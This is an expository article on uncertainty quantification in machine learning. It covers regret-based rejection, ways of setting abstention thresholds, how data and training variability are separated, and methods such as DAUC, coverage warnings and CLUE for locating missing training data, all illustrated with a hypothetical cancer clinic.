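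Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, base the decision on regret, the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. If every wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1 and several models are equally plausible, the expected regret is

E = (average of each model's highest class probability) − (highest class probability in the averaged prediction).

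For patient C, four models give cancer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Each model gives one outcome, cancer or no cancer, a probability of 0.9, but their averaged prediction is 0.5, so the regret is 0.4. If the clinic could find out which models were right, it would expect to avoid 40 errors among 100 such patients. For patient B, all four models predict 0.5, so the regret is 0 because no model could do better than guess.

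The system withholds a prediction when the regret exceeds δ, the penalty for withholding one. If δ is 0.2, the clinic would withhold the prediction for patient C but give the one for patient B. A conventional rule based on total expected error would treat both patients the same, because that error is 0.5 for each.

Franc and Paplham prove that this rule minimises expected regret plus the penalty for rejections. With logarithmic loss, the regret equals the entropy difference that many ensembles already use, and with squared error, it equals the variance between the models' average predictions. This is a good reason to put a threshold on those quantities, even if they don't measure ignorance in general. But the rule would give B's doctor a prediction that is wrong half the time, so a clinic that wants few errors still needs a separate limit on total uncertainty.

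In one of their examples, the training inputs cluster around 0, but the labels are least noisy around −8. A rule that uses the exact noise variance and abstains when it exceeds 1 would answer only between about −12.7 and −3.3, where fewer than one in a thousand training examples fall. With ten typical training examples, the regret is about 0.3 at 0 and well above 1 at −8. A system that abstains when regret exceeds 1 would therefore answer near 0 and abstain near −8.

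Franc and Paplham tested the rule only on simulated curves, where they could calculate everything exactly. Over 3,000 trials, the rule had the lowest regret at every training-set size, as the proof suggests. When the training sets were small, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well because most of the uncertainty was epistemic.

A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), compared 14 practical methods on real image collections in which several people had labelled each picture. The spread of the labels served as an estimate of the true class probabilities, so the researchers could estimate the regret of each prediction. On one collection, with about 50 labellers per picture, they ranked the methods by how well they identified high regret and by how well they detected unfamiliar images. The two rankings were very different, with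 a correlation of 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were fairly similar to the training data and 0.04 when they were very different from it. A clinic that picks a method because it detects unfamiliar images well may therefore get one that is poor at identifying avoidable errors.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty often made little practical difference. On the same collection, the ranking by regret had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by ordinary error detection, because the pictures with the most avoidable error also had the most error overall. Paplhám and colleagues prove that a system with limits on both error and regret should put its threshold on

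(1 − λ) × aleatoric + λ × epistemic,

with λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½, patients B and C both score 0.25. At λ = ¾, B scores 0.125 and C scores 0.325.

The proof assumes that the system has exact values for both quantities, and current estimates are far from exact. On the two datasets where the weighting could have helped most, the best weighted sum brought a typical method only 4 and 9 percent closer to the ideal than its best single estimate did. Most datasets can't be used to test whether a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty properly, because the true values of the two rise and fall together.

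### Setting the threshold

Developers can start from a maximum error rate, a minimum share of inputs that the system must answer, or a penalty for each abstention, as Ruggieri and Pugnana explain. Suppose the clinic wants the system to answer for 90 percent of its patients. It measures the model's uncertainty on records kept out of training and sets the threshold at the level that 10 percent of those records exceed. Using the training records instead could set the threshold too low, because uncertainty tends to be lower on examples the model was trained on.

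The clinic must then decide whether to keep that level fixed or to withhold the most uncertain 10 percent every day. If all of a day's patients are in their twenties, a fixed level could lead to a warning for every one of them, provided the uncertainty measure accounts for age. Withholding 10 percent would leave the other 90 percent without a warning.

A fixed uncertainty threshold doesn't work for all models and datasets. In the study by Mikriukov and colleagues, the random forest's average epistemic uncertainty was 0.083 on Wine Quality and 0.0083 on Dry Bean. With a threshold of 0.05, a system would probably withhold most explanations for Wine Quality and very few for Dry Bean.

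Some measures have no suitable threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that a detector of unusual inputs must be able to score new inputs higher than any training example. Otherwise, a threshold above the highest training score rejects nothing, and a lower one rejects some of the training data.

The student-performance study by Thuy and Benoit shows how much the best threshold for withholding predictions can vary. They trained their networks on data from a programming course, and the hardest test used data from a course on the ancient Greek hero. They counted a decision as right if the system showed a correct prediction or withheld a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of predictions to withhold to get the most decisions right.

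| Students tested | Ordinary network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same course, same term | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same course, next term | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Greek course, next term | 100 | 80 | 80 |

On the Greek course, the ensemble made the right decision for 80 percent of students when it withheld 80 percent of its predictions. Given its accuracy of 31 percent, it would show 20 predictions per 100 students and get 15 or 16 of them right. An adviser who needed 95 percent accuracy would have to withhold 95 of every 100 predictions. Thuy and Benoit therefore say that no single threshold is best, and suggest withholding predictions until the rest are accurate enough or the budget for human experts runs out.

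The adviser couldn't have found either figure in advance. On the programming course in its original term, the best share to withhold was zero, and the Greek course's results arrive only after the students have finished. With the ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, an adviser using a fixed uncertainty threshold from the programming course would at least have withheld more predictions, because both methods gave higher uncertainty on the Greek course.

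Developers who do have suitable test data can weigh the harm of showing a bad explanation against the harm of withholding a good one. If showing a bad one is k times as harmful, the system should withhold any explanation whose chance of being bad exceeds 1/(k + 1), which is 20 percent for k = 4. The table applies the same comparison to 1,000 explanations from the Rice dataset, with figures again calculated from the published precision and recall.

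| Share withheld | Unstable explanations shown | Stable explanations withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 123 | 0 |
| 10% | 57 | 33 |
| 30% | 1 | 178 |
| 50% | 0 | 377 |

Raising the share of explanations withheld from 10 to 30 percent withholds about 55 more unstable explanations and about 145 more stable ones. This is worthwhile if showing an unstable explanation is at least 2.6 times as bad as withholding a stable one. Raising the share to 50 percent withholds another 199 stable explanations but only one or two more unstable ones, which is hard to justify unless an unstable explanation could do serious harm.

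Stradiotti and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, which is to withhold the same share of explanations as were bad in the training data. On Rice that would be about 12 percent, and users would still see around 50 unstable explanations in every 1,000 because uncertainty doesn't perfectly predict which explanations are unstable. In the clinic, a needless warning for a patient like A might lead to a second test, while a missing warning for patient C could result in treatment for a cancer she doesn't have. The clinic would therefore have good reason to set its threshold low and accept many needless warnings.

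## Separating missing data from inadequate training and other causes

A doctor who learns that the clinic's model had too little relevant data or training will probably ask the clinic to fix the problem. Training the networks for longer might take an afternoon, while collecting records of women in their twenties would take much longer. Either could be wasted effort if the problem has another cause.

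High epistemic uncertainty can have at least four causes. The clinic may have too few records like the patient's. Training may have stopped too early, or may produce a different network each time it is run. The type of model may not suit the way the disease behaves. Or the input may be corrupted, as when a nurse enters a marker value of 900 instead of 90. In that case, someone should check the form.

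### Data variability and training variability

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) divides the gap between a trained network and the best possible predictor into three parts. Approximation error is what would remain with unlimited data, because this type of network can't represent the true relationship. Data variability arises because a clinic, for example, happened to collect these 1,000 records and not another 1,000. Training variability, which the paper calls procedural variability, is the difference between one network and the average of all the networks the same records could have produced. It comes from random starting weights, the order of the examples and sometimes the length of training.

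*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds distribution shift as a separate source of uncertainty. It also points out that unlimited data and ideal training would remove data and training variability, but the bias of an unsuitable model would remain until someone changed the model.

To estimate the two kinds of variability, the clinic can train networks on several datasets, using several seeds for each. (A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices.) The variance of the predictions for one patient then splits exactly:

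total variance = average over datasets of (variance across seeds) + variance across datasets of (average across seeds).

The first term is training variability and the second is data variability. The table applies the formula to patient C and to a new patient D, who is 51 and has a marker of 55. The clinic has records of only a few women that young with a marker near the boundary, so the boundary there moves whenever the records change.

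| Patient | Dataset 1, two seeds | Dataset 2, two seeds | Training variability | Data variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| D | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 |

All the variation for patient C comes from the seeds, but the underlying problem is missing data. The seed determines whether the model learns the flat rule or the bent one only because neither dataset includes young women. The clinic would therefore be wrong to conclude that its training was inadequate. The two terms describe what the experimenter varied, which may not be what needs fixing.

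Huang and colleagues show that averaging m networks divides training variability by m but does not change data variability. An ensemble of ten would cut patient C's variance from 0.16 to 0.016, while patient D's would stay at 0.04. Patient C's prediction would then be more stable, but it would still be based on the same data.

They also propose a way to remove training variability with less compute. They train a second network from the same starting weights on the same inputs, but replace every label with the average output of untrained networks, which is about zero. Because this training doesn't use the real labels, anything the second network's output adds to that average comes from its starting weights. Subtracting this amount from the first network's prediction gives the prediction of an infinitely large ensemble. The proof covers only very wide networks that predict a number, and it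 assumes the starting weights are the only source of randomness.

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) presented their first version of the split and assumed that data and training variability are uncorrelated, which they now consider too restrictive.

### Estimates from real datasets

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured both parts on four datasets. They simulated new datasets with a version of the bootstrap that kept every existing example but gave each a random weight, so some counted more than others. For CIFAR-10, they made 25 such datasets and trained 25 networks on each, plus an ordinary ensemble of 25 on the original data, for a total of 650 networks.

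They split the entropy difference the same way as the variance above. Patient C would get 0.53 bits of training variability, and patient D would get 0.12 bits of data variability. The table shows the size of the data part relative to the training part.

| Dataset | Training examples | Data part ÷ training part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 |
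| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 |

The ordinary ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was 84 to 98 percent as large as the training part and ranked the inputs almost identically, which makes sense because the ensemble's members differ only in their seeds.

Jain and Bates suggest that developers who want to reduce uncertainty may gain more from a bigger ensemble than from more data. This is reasonable advice for getting steadier predictions on familiar inputs, but it would not help patient C, because the bootstrap can only reweight existing records. A small data part therefore doesn't show that the clinic has enough data.

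The bootstrap may also understate how much predictions would change with fresh data. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of AI agents trained by reinforcement learning, compared subsampled data with fresh data on its hardest task. With independently collected batches of training data, the agents' scores had a standard deviation of 0.36, and three of ten runs failed almost completely. With subsamples of a single batch, the standard deviation was 0.18, and none of 24 runs failed that badly.

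The study also crossed three independent batches with eight seeds. On the hardest task, the choice of batch accounted for 48 percent of the variance, while the seed accounted for at most 10 percent on any task. Jain and Bates found the opposite, but the two results are hard to compare because one concerns an agent's overall score and the other concerns predictions for single inputs. A clinic can't assume that the effect of either batch or seed is negligible without measuring it.

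### Errors that all the models share

Variation reveals nothing about a mistake that every model makes. This is the first argument of Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. (It is unrelated to the position paper on language-model agents.)

Suppose taxi trips on a certain route take 14 minutes on average, with a variance of 1, but all ten networks in an ensemble predict 10 minutes. Many networks for such tasks also learn to predict the size of the noise. They learn it from their own errors, so each would arrive at a variance of

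(14 − 10)² + 1 = 17.

The ensemble would then give an aleatoric uncertainty of 17 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0. The correct aleatoric figure is 1, and the other 16 comes from a bad fit that a better model could remove. A user would read that trip times on this route are very unpredictable.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, an ensemble of ten networks missed the oscillations, overestimated the aleatoric uncertainty and had little epistemic uncertainty. More training points made the networks' predictions more similar, even where they were still wrong.

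Developers introduce some of this bias deliberately through regularization, which keeps networks simple so that they don't fit the noise in small datasets. Regularization makes networks vary less and can pull all of them away from the truth in the same direction. Stronger regularization can therefore lower the epistemic reading without adding any knowledge, much as the restriction to straight-line boundaries did for patient C.

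Second, they argue that each method captures only some of the variance. To get a reference value, they drew 20 fresh datasets from the artificial curve and trained ten networks on each. With 100 training points per dataset, the average variance across all 200 networks was 0.041, while a single deep ensemble gave 0.007. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. An ensemble trained on bootstrapped data did no better. Training variability also fell as the datasets grew, which supports the point about patient C, since the random seed affects the result less when there is more data.

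They repeated the test on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, which they divided into 100 separate datasets with five networks each. The variance (on a logarithmic scale) can be worked out from the published differences:

| Quantity | Variance |
|---|---|
| Training variability | 0.0096 |
| Data variability | 0.0033 |
| Total | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble's estimate | 0.0083 |

The ensemble's estimate was too low for most of the test trips and much closer to the training part alone.

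Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately on held-out data, using several methods together, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. The last recommendation needs care because an estimate that leaves out the bias can still overstate the variance. On the taxi data, three of the seven methods gave average estimates above the total variance, and one was almost nine times too high.

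### Changing one cause at a time

An estimate that measures missing knowledge should change when researchers remove data, but not when they only add noise. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* with two experiments. In one, they trained on between 1 and 100 percent of the data. In the other, they kept all the data but shuffled a growing share of the labels. They then calculated how strongly each estimate correlated with the error rate. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, using the entropy formula.

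| Change | Estimate | Ideal | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less data | Epistemic | 1 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Less data | Aleatoric | 0 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| More label noise | Aleatoric | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| More label noise | Epistemic | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The epistemic estimates responded to missing data as they should, and only weakly to noise. The aleatoric estimates changed a lot with the amount of data, although the noise in the images was the same. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly reports that more training examples clearly lowered the epistemic estimate but also raised the aleatoric one on average.

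Results were worse on a small set of brain recordings, where a deep ensemble's epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.93 with the error caused by shuffled labels. Bad labels might then trigger a report of missing training. Part of the rise in the epistemic estimate may be legitimate, though, since noisy labels carry less information. If 90 of 100 similar patients have cancer, the variance of the estimated proportion is 0.9 × 0.1 / 100, or 0.0009. If 50 do, the variance is 0.0025, so the clinic would need almost three times as many records for the same precision.

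*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) allows for a small response by dividing the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one. If label noise doubled the aleatoric estimate and raised the epistemic one by 40 percent, the ratio would be 0.4. The paper treats a ratio above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

Too little training can raise a network's aleatoric uncertainty, which makes it look like noise in the data. De Jong and colleagues normally gave smaller datasets more passes through the data, so that every network got about the same number of updates. Without this adjustment, networks trained on few examples of the interlocking crescents learned too simple a boundary and gave higher aleatoric uncertainty. This might explain why Wimmer and colleagues saw the aleatoric estimate fall on CIFAR-10 as the training set grew, while de Jong and colleagues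 saw it rise. It also means that a message blaming a lack of training could miss models that stopped training too early, if the message is triggered by a threshold on epistemic uncertainty.

They also removed one class from the training data to see which estimate would pick out its images at test time. Epistemic uncertainty should have picked them out, and aleatoric uncertainty should have done no better than chance (0.5). Averaged over four datasets, the deep ensemble scored 0.741 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.743 for aleatoric. A clinic couldn't have told by comparing the two estimates that a whole class was missing.

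The two were harder to separate in a larger benchmark. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy formula to twelve methods and concluded that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates capture much the same thing. The rank correlation between the estimates was at least 0.78 for every method on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10.

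De Jong and colleagues reply that if the true uncertainties are correlated, for instance because ambiguous images are also rare, good estimates should be correlated too. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection and put the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet at 0.45 at most. De Jong and colleagues also suspect the use of pretrained networks, which have already learned from another dataset. When they fine-tuned three copies of one pretrained network on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimates were tiny, and both estimates responded strongly to the wrong change. In their own ImageNet ensemble, which they trained from scratch, the epistemic estimate barely responded to label noise (0.015).

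Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations in the benchmark were even higher on CIFAR-10, where de Jong and colleagues believe the networks were trained from scratch. But ensemble members that share a pretrained network may also share its mistakes, which is a good reason to repeat these tests on any such ensemble.

Mucsányi and colleagues had more success with two unrelated measures, distance from the training data in feature space and the uncertainty of an ordinary network, which had a rank correlation of only 0.15. Distance was also the best measure for detecting corrupted photographs, but they had tuned it on the same corruptions at the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was stronger.

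### The companies with average competitiveness

In *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions*, Abeyrathna and Hafver (2025) tried to find out why a model was uncertain by training a second model to predict its uncertainty. Their data described 250 companies, some of which went bankrupt. They used three features (management risk, financial flexibility and competitiveness), each rated negative, average or positive.

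The model was a Tsetlin machine, which learns short logical rules that vote for or against a class. With only four rules, it classified 98.4 percent of the companies correctly. In effect, it predicted bankruptcy whenever competitiveness was negative.

To measure uncertainty, they trained a probabilistic version alongside it, using the same feedback. This version chooses its rules partly at random each time, so they ran it 100 times per company. If between 20 and 80 percent of the runs predicted bankruptcy, they labelled the company uncertain. They then trained another Tsetlin machine to distinguish the 52 uncertain companies from the other 198, and it learned that uncertainty is high when competitiveness is average.

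The counts don't support turning this into a report that the model was trained on too few companies with average competitiveness. Of the 56 such companies, 52 stayed solvent. Even allowing for the small sample, the true share is probably between 83 and 97 percent (a 95 percent interval), so one could predict solvency with some confidence from the count alone. The other two features could divide these companies into nine groups of only about six each, but the learned rule about uncertainty doesn't include either feature.

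The learner is a more likely cause. Abeyrathna and Hafver describe how often each rule in the probabilistic version is active, and the table gives this as the usual number of votes. The company counts follow from their published totals.

| Competitiveness | Companies | Bankrupt | Votes for bankruptcy | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 103 | 103 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 56 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
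| Positive | 91 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Companies with average competitiveness usually produce a tie. The prediction then depends on how the program breaks ties and on the occasional run in which a rule drops out. The probabilistic version predicted bankruptcy for most of these companies and was right about only 78.4 percent of all 250 companies, compared with 98.4 percent for the ordinary version. The two versions had the same data and the same number of rules but gave opposite answers for this group, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the main reason.

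The second model was still useful because it directed attention to the right group. It learned where the uncertainty was high, but Abeyrathna and Hafver had to inspect the rules and the counts to see why. The four companies that did go bankrupt are a separate problem. They might be noise, or one of the three features left out of the model might explain them.

To remedy this, Abeyrathna and Hafver added 500 samples and changed the labels to match the assumption that an expert would classify every company with average competitiveness as solvent. Accuracy rose to nearly 99.5 percent, and far fewer predictions were uncertain.

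The gain in accuracy doesn't show that the model had lacked data, because the amount of data and the mix of labels changed together. It may not even reflect a better rule. If the ordinary version kept its old rule, made the same four errors on the original companies and got all 500 new samples right, its accuracy would be 746 out of 750, or 99.47 percent. Adding 500 samples with the original mix of labels would have been a useful comparison, and so would retraining on the original 250 with more rules or more time.

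### Testing a diagnosis by intervention

The clinic can test its explanation for the model's uncertainty by making one change at a time and comparing the result with a control. It needs labelled test data from the kind of patients the model was uncertain about, because it has to measure error as well as uncertainty.

| Change | Cause it tests |
|---|---|
| Add records of similar patients | Missing data |
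| Train for longer on the same records | Training that stopped too early |
| Use new seeds, then average more networks | Unstable training |
| Allow a more flexible model or add a feature | Unsuitable model or missing information |
| Measure the input again | Corrupted input |

Suppose the clinic obtains records of 400 women in their twenties. It keeps 200 for testing and adds the other 200 to the training data. The control model gets 200 more women over 50 instead, with the same seeds and the same number of updates. Without that last condition, the model with more data would also train for longer, and the clinic couldn't tell which change had helped. The results for the young test patients might look like this:

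| Model | Epistemic uncertainty (bits) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.53 | 40% |
| 200 more women over 50 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 200 women in their twenties | 0.20 | 15% |

The error falls by 25 points with the relevant records and by 2 points with the others, so about 23 points of the improvement depend on whose records the clinic added. This would be strong evidence that the model lacked data. If training for longer on the original records had produced the same fall, the clinic would not have needed to collect more.

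A fall in uncertainty alone proves little, because longer training might lead every network to learn the flat rule. If the error falls and the uncertainty doesn't, the change has helped, but the uncertainty measure doesn't reflect the improvement.

One run of each model isn't enough either. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) warns that the variation between runs can jump at certain training-set sizes, so a single result can become less reliable even as the data grow. If three in ten runs fail, as in the study of agents, a single run has a 70 percent chance of missing the failure. The clinic should repeat both the control and the changed model with several seeds and, if possible, with several independently collected sets of new records.

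Young proposes a formal test for whether more of the same data could help. When the existing kind of data can't distinguish between the remaining possibilities, adding more of it never lowers the true epistemic uncertainty on average, so a statistically significant fall rules that situation out. In Young's experiments, the test gave the right answer in all ten runs of each of two control cases. The clinic, however, has only an estimate of the true uncertainty.

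It is also possible that no change to the data or training would help. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits the difference in error between two groups into noise, bias and variance. It proves that if the noise differs, no model can treat the groups equally without extra information or a deliberate loss of accuracy. If the marker is less informative in young women, the clinic needs another kind of blood test.

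For patient C, the biggest obstacle is that the clinic has no young women to test the model on. It can simulate this gap by leaving older women out of the training data and adding them back in stages. It can also create the other faults on purpose, by stopping training early, shuffling labels or mistyping markers, and record how the uncertainty and the error change with each. This would show the pattern each fault produces in the clinic's own models, but the patterns for women of 25 might still differ from those for women of 70.

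## Finding which data are missing

Once the clinic concludes that its model lacks data, it has to decide whose records to collect. An epistemic uncertainty of 0.53 bits for patient C doesn't show whether the gap concerns her age, her marker level or the combination of the two. The clinic can look for the gap by plotting the records when there are only two features, but it needs another method for 200 features or a million photographs.

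### Sorting uncertain cases into types

Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, sort the inputs that a classifier is uncertain about into three types, only one of which clearly calls for new data. Their method, DAUC (also known as DAUX), needs a trained classifier, its training data and a separate set of labelled validation examples. It measures how densely a dataset D of N examples surrounds an input x:

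p(x | D) = (1/N) Σ κ(g(x), g(x′)).

Here g(x) is the network's feature vector for x, and the sum runs over every example x′ in D. The kernel κ is large for similar vectors and falls toward zero as they get further apart.

An input counts as out-of-distribution if its density is lower than that of every training example. With a bell-shaped kernel one standard deviation wide, each woman in the records adds 1 to her own sum. A woman 3.6 standard deviations away from patient C adds only 0.0015 to C's sum, so C's density would be far below the threshold. But like other measures based on learned features, DAUC would not flag C if the network did not use age.

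The other two types depend on the validation examples. For a patient whom the model predicts to have cancer, DAUC calculates

boundary score = density of healthy women whom the model classified correctly,

misclassification score = density of healthy women whom the model wrongly classified as having cancer.

A patient can score highly on both. Sun and colleagues set the threshold for the misclassification score so that the share of validation examples above it equals the model's error rate. If the model gets 8 percent of them wrong, the top 8 percent of scores count as high.

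| Type | What surrounds the input | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution | Hardly any training examples | New labelled data from that part of the input space |
| Boundary | Correctly classified examples of another class | Fine-tuning, possibly with more data |
| Misclassification | Examples that the model got wrong in the same way | A different model or a different training set |

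The boundary type includes cases that need different remedies. Neither fine-tuning nor more records would help with patient B, but more records would help with patient D, the 51-year-old near the boundary who resembles few women in the records. DAUC would probably put both in the boundary type, and the clinic would have to count the nearby records to tell them apart.

In one test, Sun and colleagues added a small cluster of each class to the wrong side of the toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. They then trained a classifier that could only draw a straight line. DAUC put the clusters in the misclassification type. This was correct, because the training data included those clusters and the classifier got them wrong because it was limited to a straight line.

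A second test used handwritten digits, artificial digits halfway between two classes, and 1,000 pictures of clothing. DAUC identified all the clothing as out-of-distribution. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.96 for the boundary type and 0.92 for the misclassification type. Clothing is very different from digits, so the clothing result is weak evidence of how DAUC would handle cases as close to the training data as patient C.

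The uncertainty measure affects which type of missing data a developer finds first. When Sun and colleagues ranked the same images by a deep ensemble's uncertainty, the most uncertain 5 percent were almost all clothing. When they used Monte Carlo dropout, some of the clothing ranked among the least uncertain images. A developer who used dropout and examined only the most uncertain images could therefore miss the largest gap in the training data.

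*A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (Houston and Cosma, 2023) describes each case with seven measures that a doctor could understand. One measures how mixed the diagnoses of the most similar patients are, and another how far the patient's features point to different diagnoses. A third, outlierness, is the density around the patient's neighbours divided by the density around the patient, so a value of 10 means that her region is ten times as sparse as theirs. The other four are her distance from the decision boundary, how much her outlierness differs between classes, the size of the group that a decision tree assigns her to, and how mixed that group is.

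The program estimates the risk of error from these measures by grouping past cases with similar values into overlapping clusters and recording the error rate in each. A new patient who belongs 70 percent to a cluster with 10 percent errors and 30 percent to one with 40 percent errors gets a risk of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40, or 19 percent. SHAP then divides this risk among the seven measures.

Houston and Cosma tried this on 4,559 patients with sepsis. For nine of ten classifiers, their estimate separated right from wrong predictions better than the classifier's own probability did. For one patient with an uncertain prediction, SHAP showed that the risk was higher because similar patients had mixed outcomes and because the patient was an outlier. Since the patient was an outlier, it might help to look for more patients like this one, although SHAP doesn't show which features are unusual.

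### Coverage warnings for a single prediction

A gap in the records exists whichever model the clinic trains on them. Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, therefore calculate their warnings from the dataset alone. They estimate two probabilities for each new case: P_o, that the case is an outlier, and P_u, that it lies in a region where the labels are mixed. To get P_o, the program

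1. finds the distance from the new case to its k-th nearest record,
2. does the same for every record in the dataset,
3. calculates the share r of records whose distance is no larger than the new case's, and
4. converts r into a probability with a bell curve, whose centre μ is 1 minus the share of records that experts believe to be outliers.

In their example, nine out of ten records have a smaller distance than the new case, so r is 0.9. With 20 percent outliers and a standard deviation of 0.1, r is one standard deviation above μ, so P_o is 0.84. For two classes, P_u is the entropy of the labels of the k nearest records.

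A strong warning requires both problems, and a weak warning requires at least one:

strong = P_o × P_u,

weak = P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u.

The table applies the default settings (ten neighbours, 10 percent outliers and a standard deviation of 0.1) to the clinic's patients and assumes that all ten of patient C's nearest neighbours had cancer.

| Patient | P_o | P_u | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
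| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |

The strong measure flags neither B nor C. The weak measure flags both, but the doctor also needs P_o and P_u to see that only C lacks similar records. Because the method compares the features directly, it flags C even though the clinic's model ignores age.

With these settings, P_o can't exceed 0.84 because r can't exceed 1. Once a case is further out than every record, the score can't show how large the gap is, so a nurse who mistypes C's marker as 900 would get the same warning as one who enters it correctly.

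Shahbazi and Asudeh imagine a judge who uses a model's prediction to decide on bail. If P_o is high and the judge wants to disregard the prediction, the judge can give the written reason that the dataset doesn't represent people like this defendant. The warning still wouldn't show a developer which defendants are missing from the dataset.

Other research on data coverage, which they review, does identify the missing group by searching for combinations of values with too few examples, such as Hispanic women. The clinic could divide ages and marker levels into bands and find that it has no records of women aged 20 to 29 with a marker above 70, which is specific enough to guide recruitment. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with three bands each have 59,049 combinations, so a clinic with 1,000 records would find almost all of them empty, including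 many that no patient will ever have.

Coverage warnings are hard to test because unusual cases are rare by definition. Shahbazi and Asudeh solved this for one dataset, of road elevations in northern Denmark, by choosing 6,400 points across the whole area and getting the true elevations from an online service. Across their experiments, models made more mistakes where the warnings were stronger. This supports using the warnings to doubt predictions, but they didn't test whether adding data where P_o is high removes the mistakes.

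### Changing the input until the uncertainty falls

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain about it. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), needs the model, the input x₀ and a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks trained on similar data, one of which compresses an input into a short code z while the other turns a code back into an input. CLUE searches for the code that minimises

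L(z) = H(x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀),

where x(z) is the input made from the code, H is the model's uncertainty about it, and d is its distance from the original. The search starts from the code for x₀ and takes up to 35 small steps downhill. Searching among codes keeps the result plausible, because the second network mostly produces inputs that resemble its training data. When Antorán and colleagues changed the pixels of a digit directly, uncertainty fell but the image just looked noisy.

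The total uncertainty for patient C is 1 bit, but it might be 0.29 bits if she were 50. If d increases by 0.01 for each year of difference, changing her age to 50 adds 0.25 to d and lowers L from 1 to 0.54, so CLUE would return a 50-year-old with a marker of 90. If d increases by 0.05 per year, the same change adds 1.25 and raises L to 1.54, so the search would not change her age. The result therefore means little unless the user sets a sensible penalty.

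Antorán and colleagues suggest that such results could show a data scientist which groups are under-represented in the training data. However, the missing records are near the original input, while the counterfactual shows where records already exist. For patient C, CLUE returns a 50-year-old with a high marker, and the clinic already has many women like that. Only the difference between the original input and the counterfactual shows that age is what makes patient C unusual.

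The counterfactual isn't advice to the person concerned either. For the bank's applicant who earns 400 thousand, CLUE might return an otherwise identical applicant who earns 80 thousand, but the real applicant shouldn't take a pay cut to make the model more certain. Changing the feature makes sense only when its recorded value is wrong, as with a mistyped marker.

A change can also lower uncertainty that no amount of data would remove. For patient B, CLUE would raise or lower the marker until she was clearly on one side of the boundary. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* that age can contribute to uncertainty even when every age group is equally common in the training data, because outcomes may vary more in some groups. Before recruiting anyone, the clinic should run CLUE on epistemic uncertainty alone and check how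 many records it has at that age.

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on artificial data whose generating process they knew completely. For epistemic uncertainty, they checked whether the suggested changes lowered the model's error without straying far from the original input. CLUE did best on the wine quality and handwritten digit data, while a method that masks some features did better on the law school and credit data. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, all three methods scored 0.71, the same as leaving the input unchanged, on a scale where 0 is best.

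They also tested whether CLUE helps people learn where a model is uncertain. Graduate students in machine learning saw one case where the model was uncertain and one where it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. They were right 82 percent of the time when CLUE supplied a similar certain case, and 62 percent when the certain case was random. Each group had only ten students, but the difference is large. It suggests that a developer could use CLUE to recognise the kinds of cases where a model is uncertain, though nobody in the study had to decide which data to collect.

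The autoencoder can introduce differences of its own. When Antorán and colleagues used one that was too small, just compressing and restoring an uncertain digit made the model more certain about it, and some of the highlighted pixels were ones the autoencoder couldn't reproduce. CLUE also needs a separate search for every case. Iversen and colleagues describe the method and its later extensions as computationally demanding and difficult to implement.

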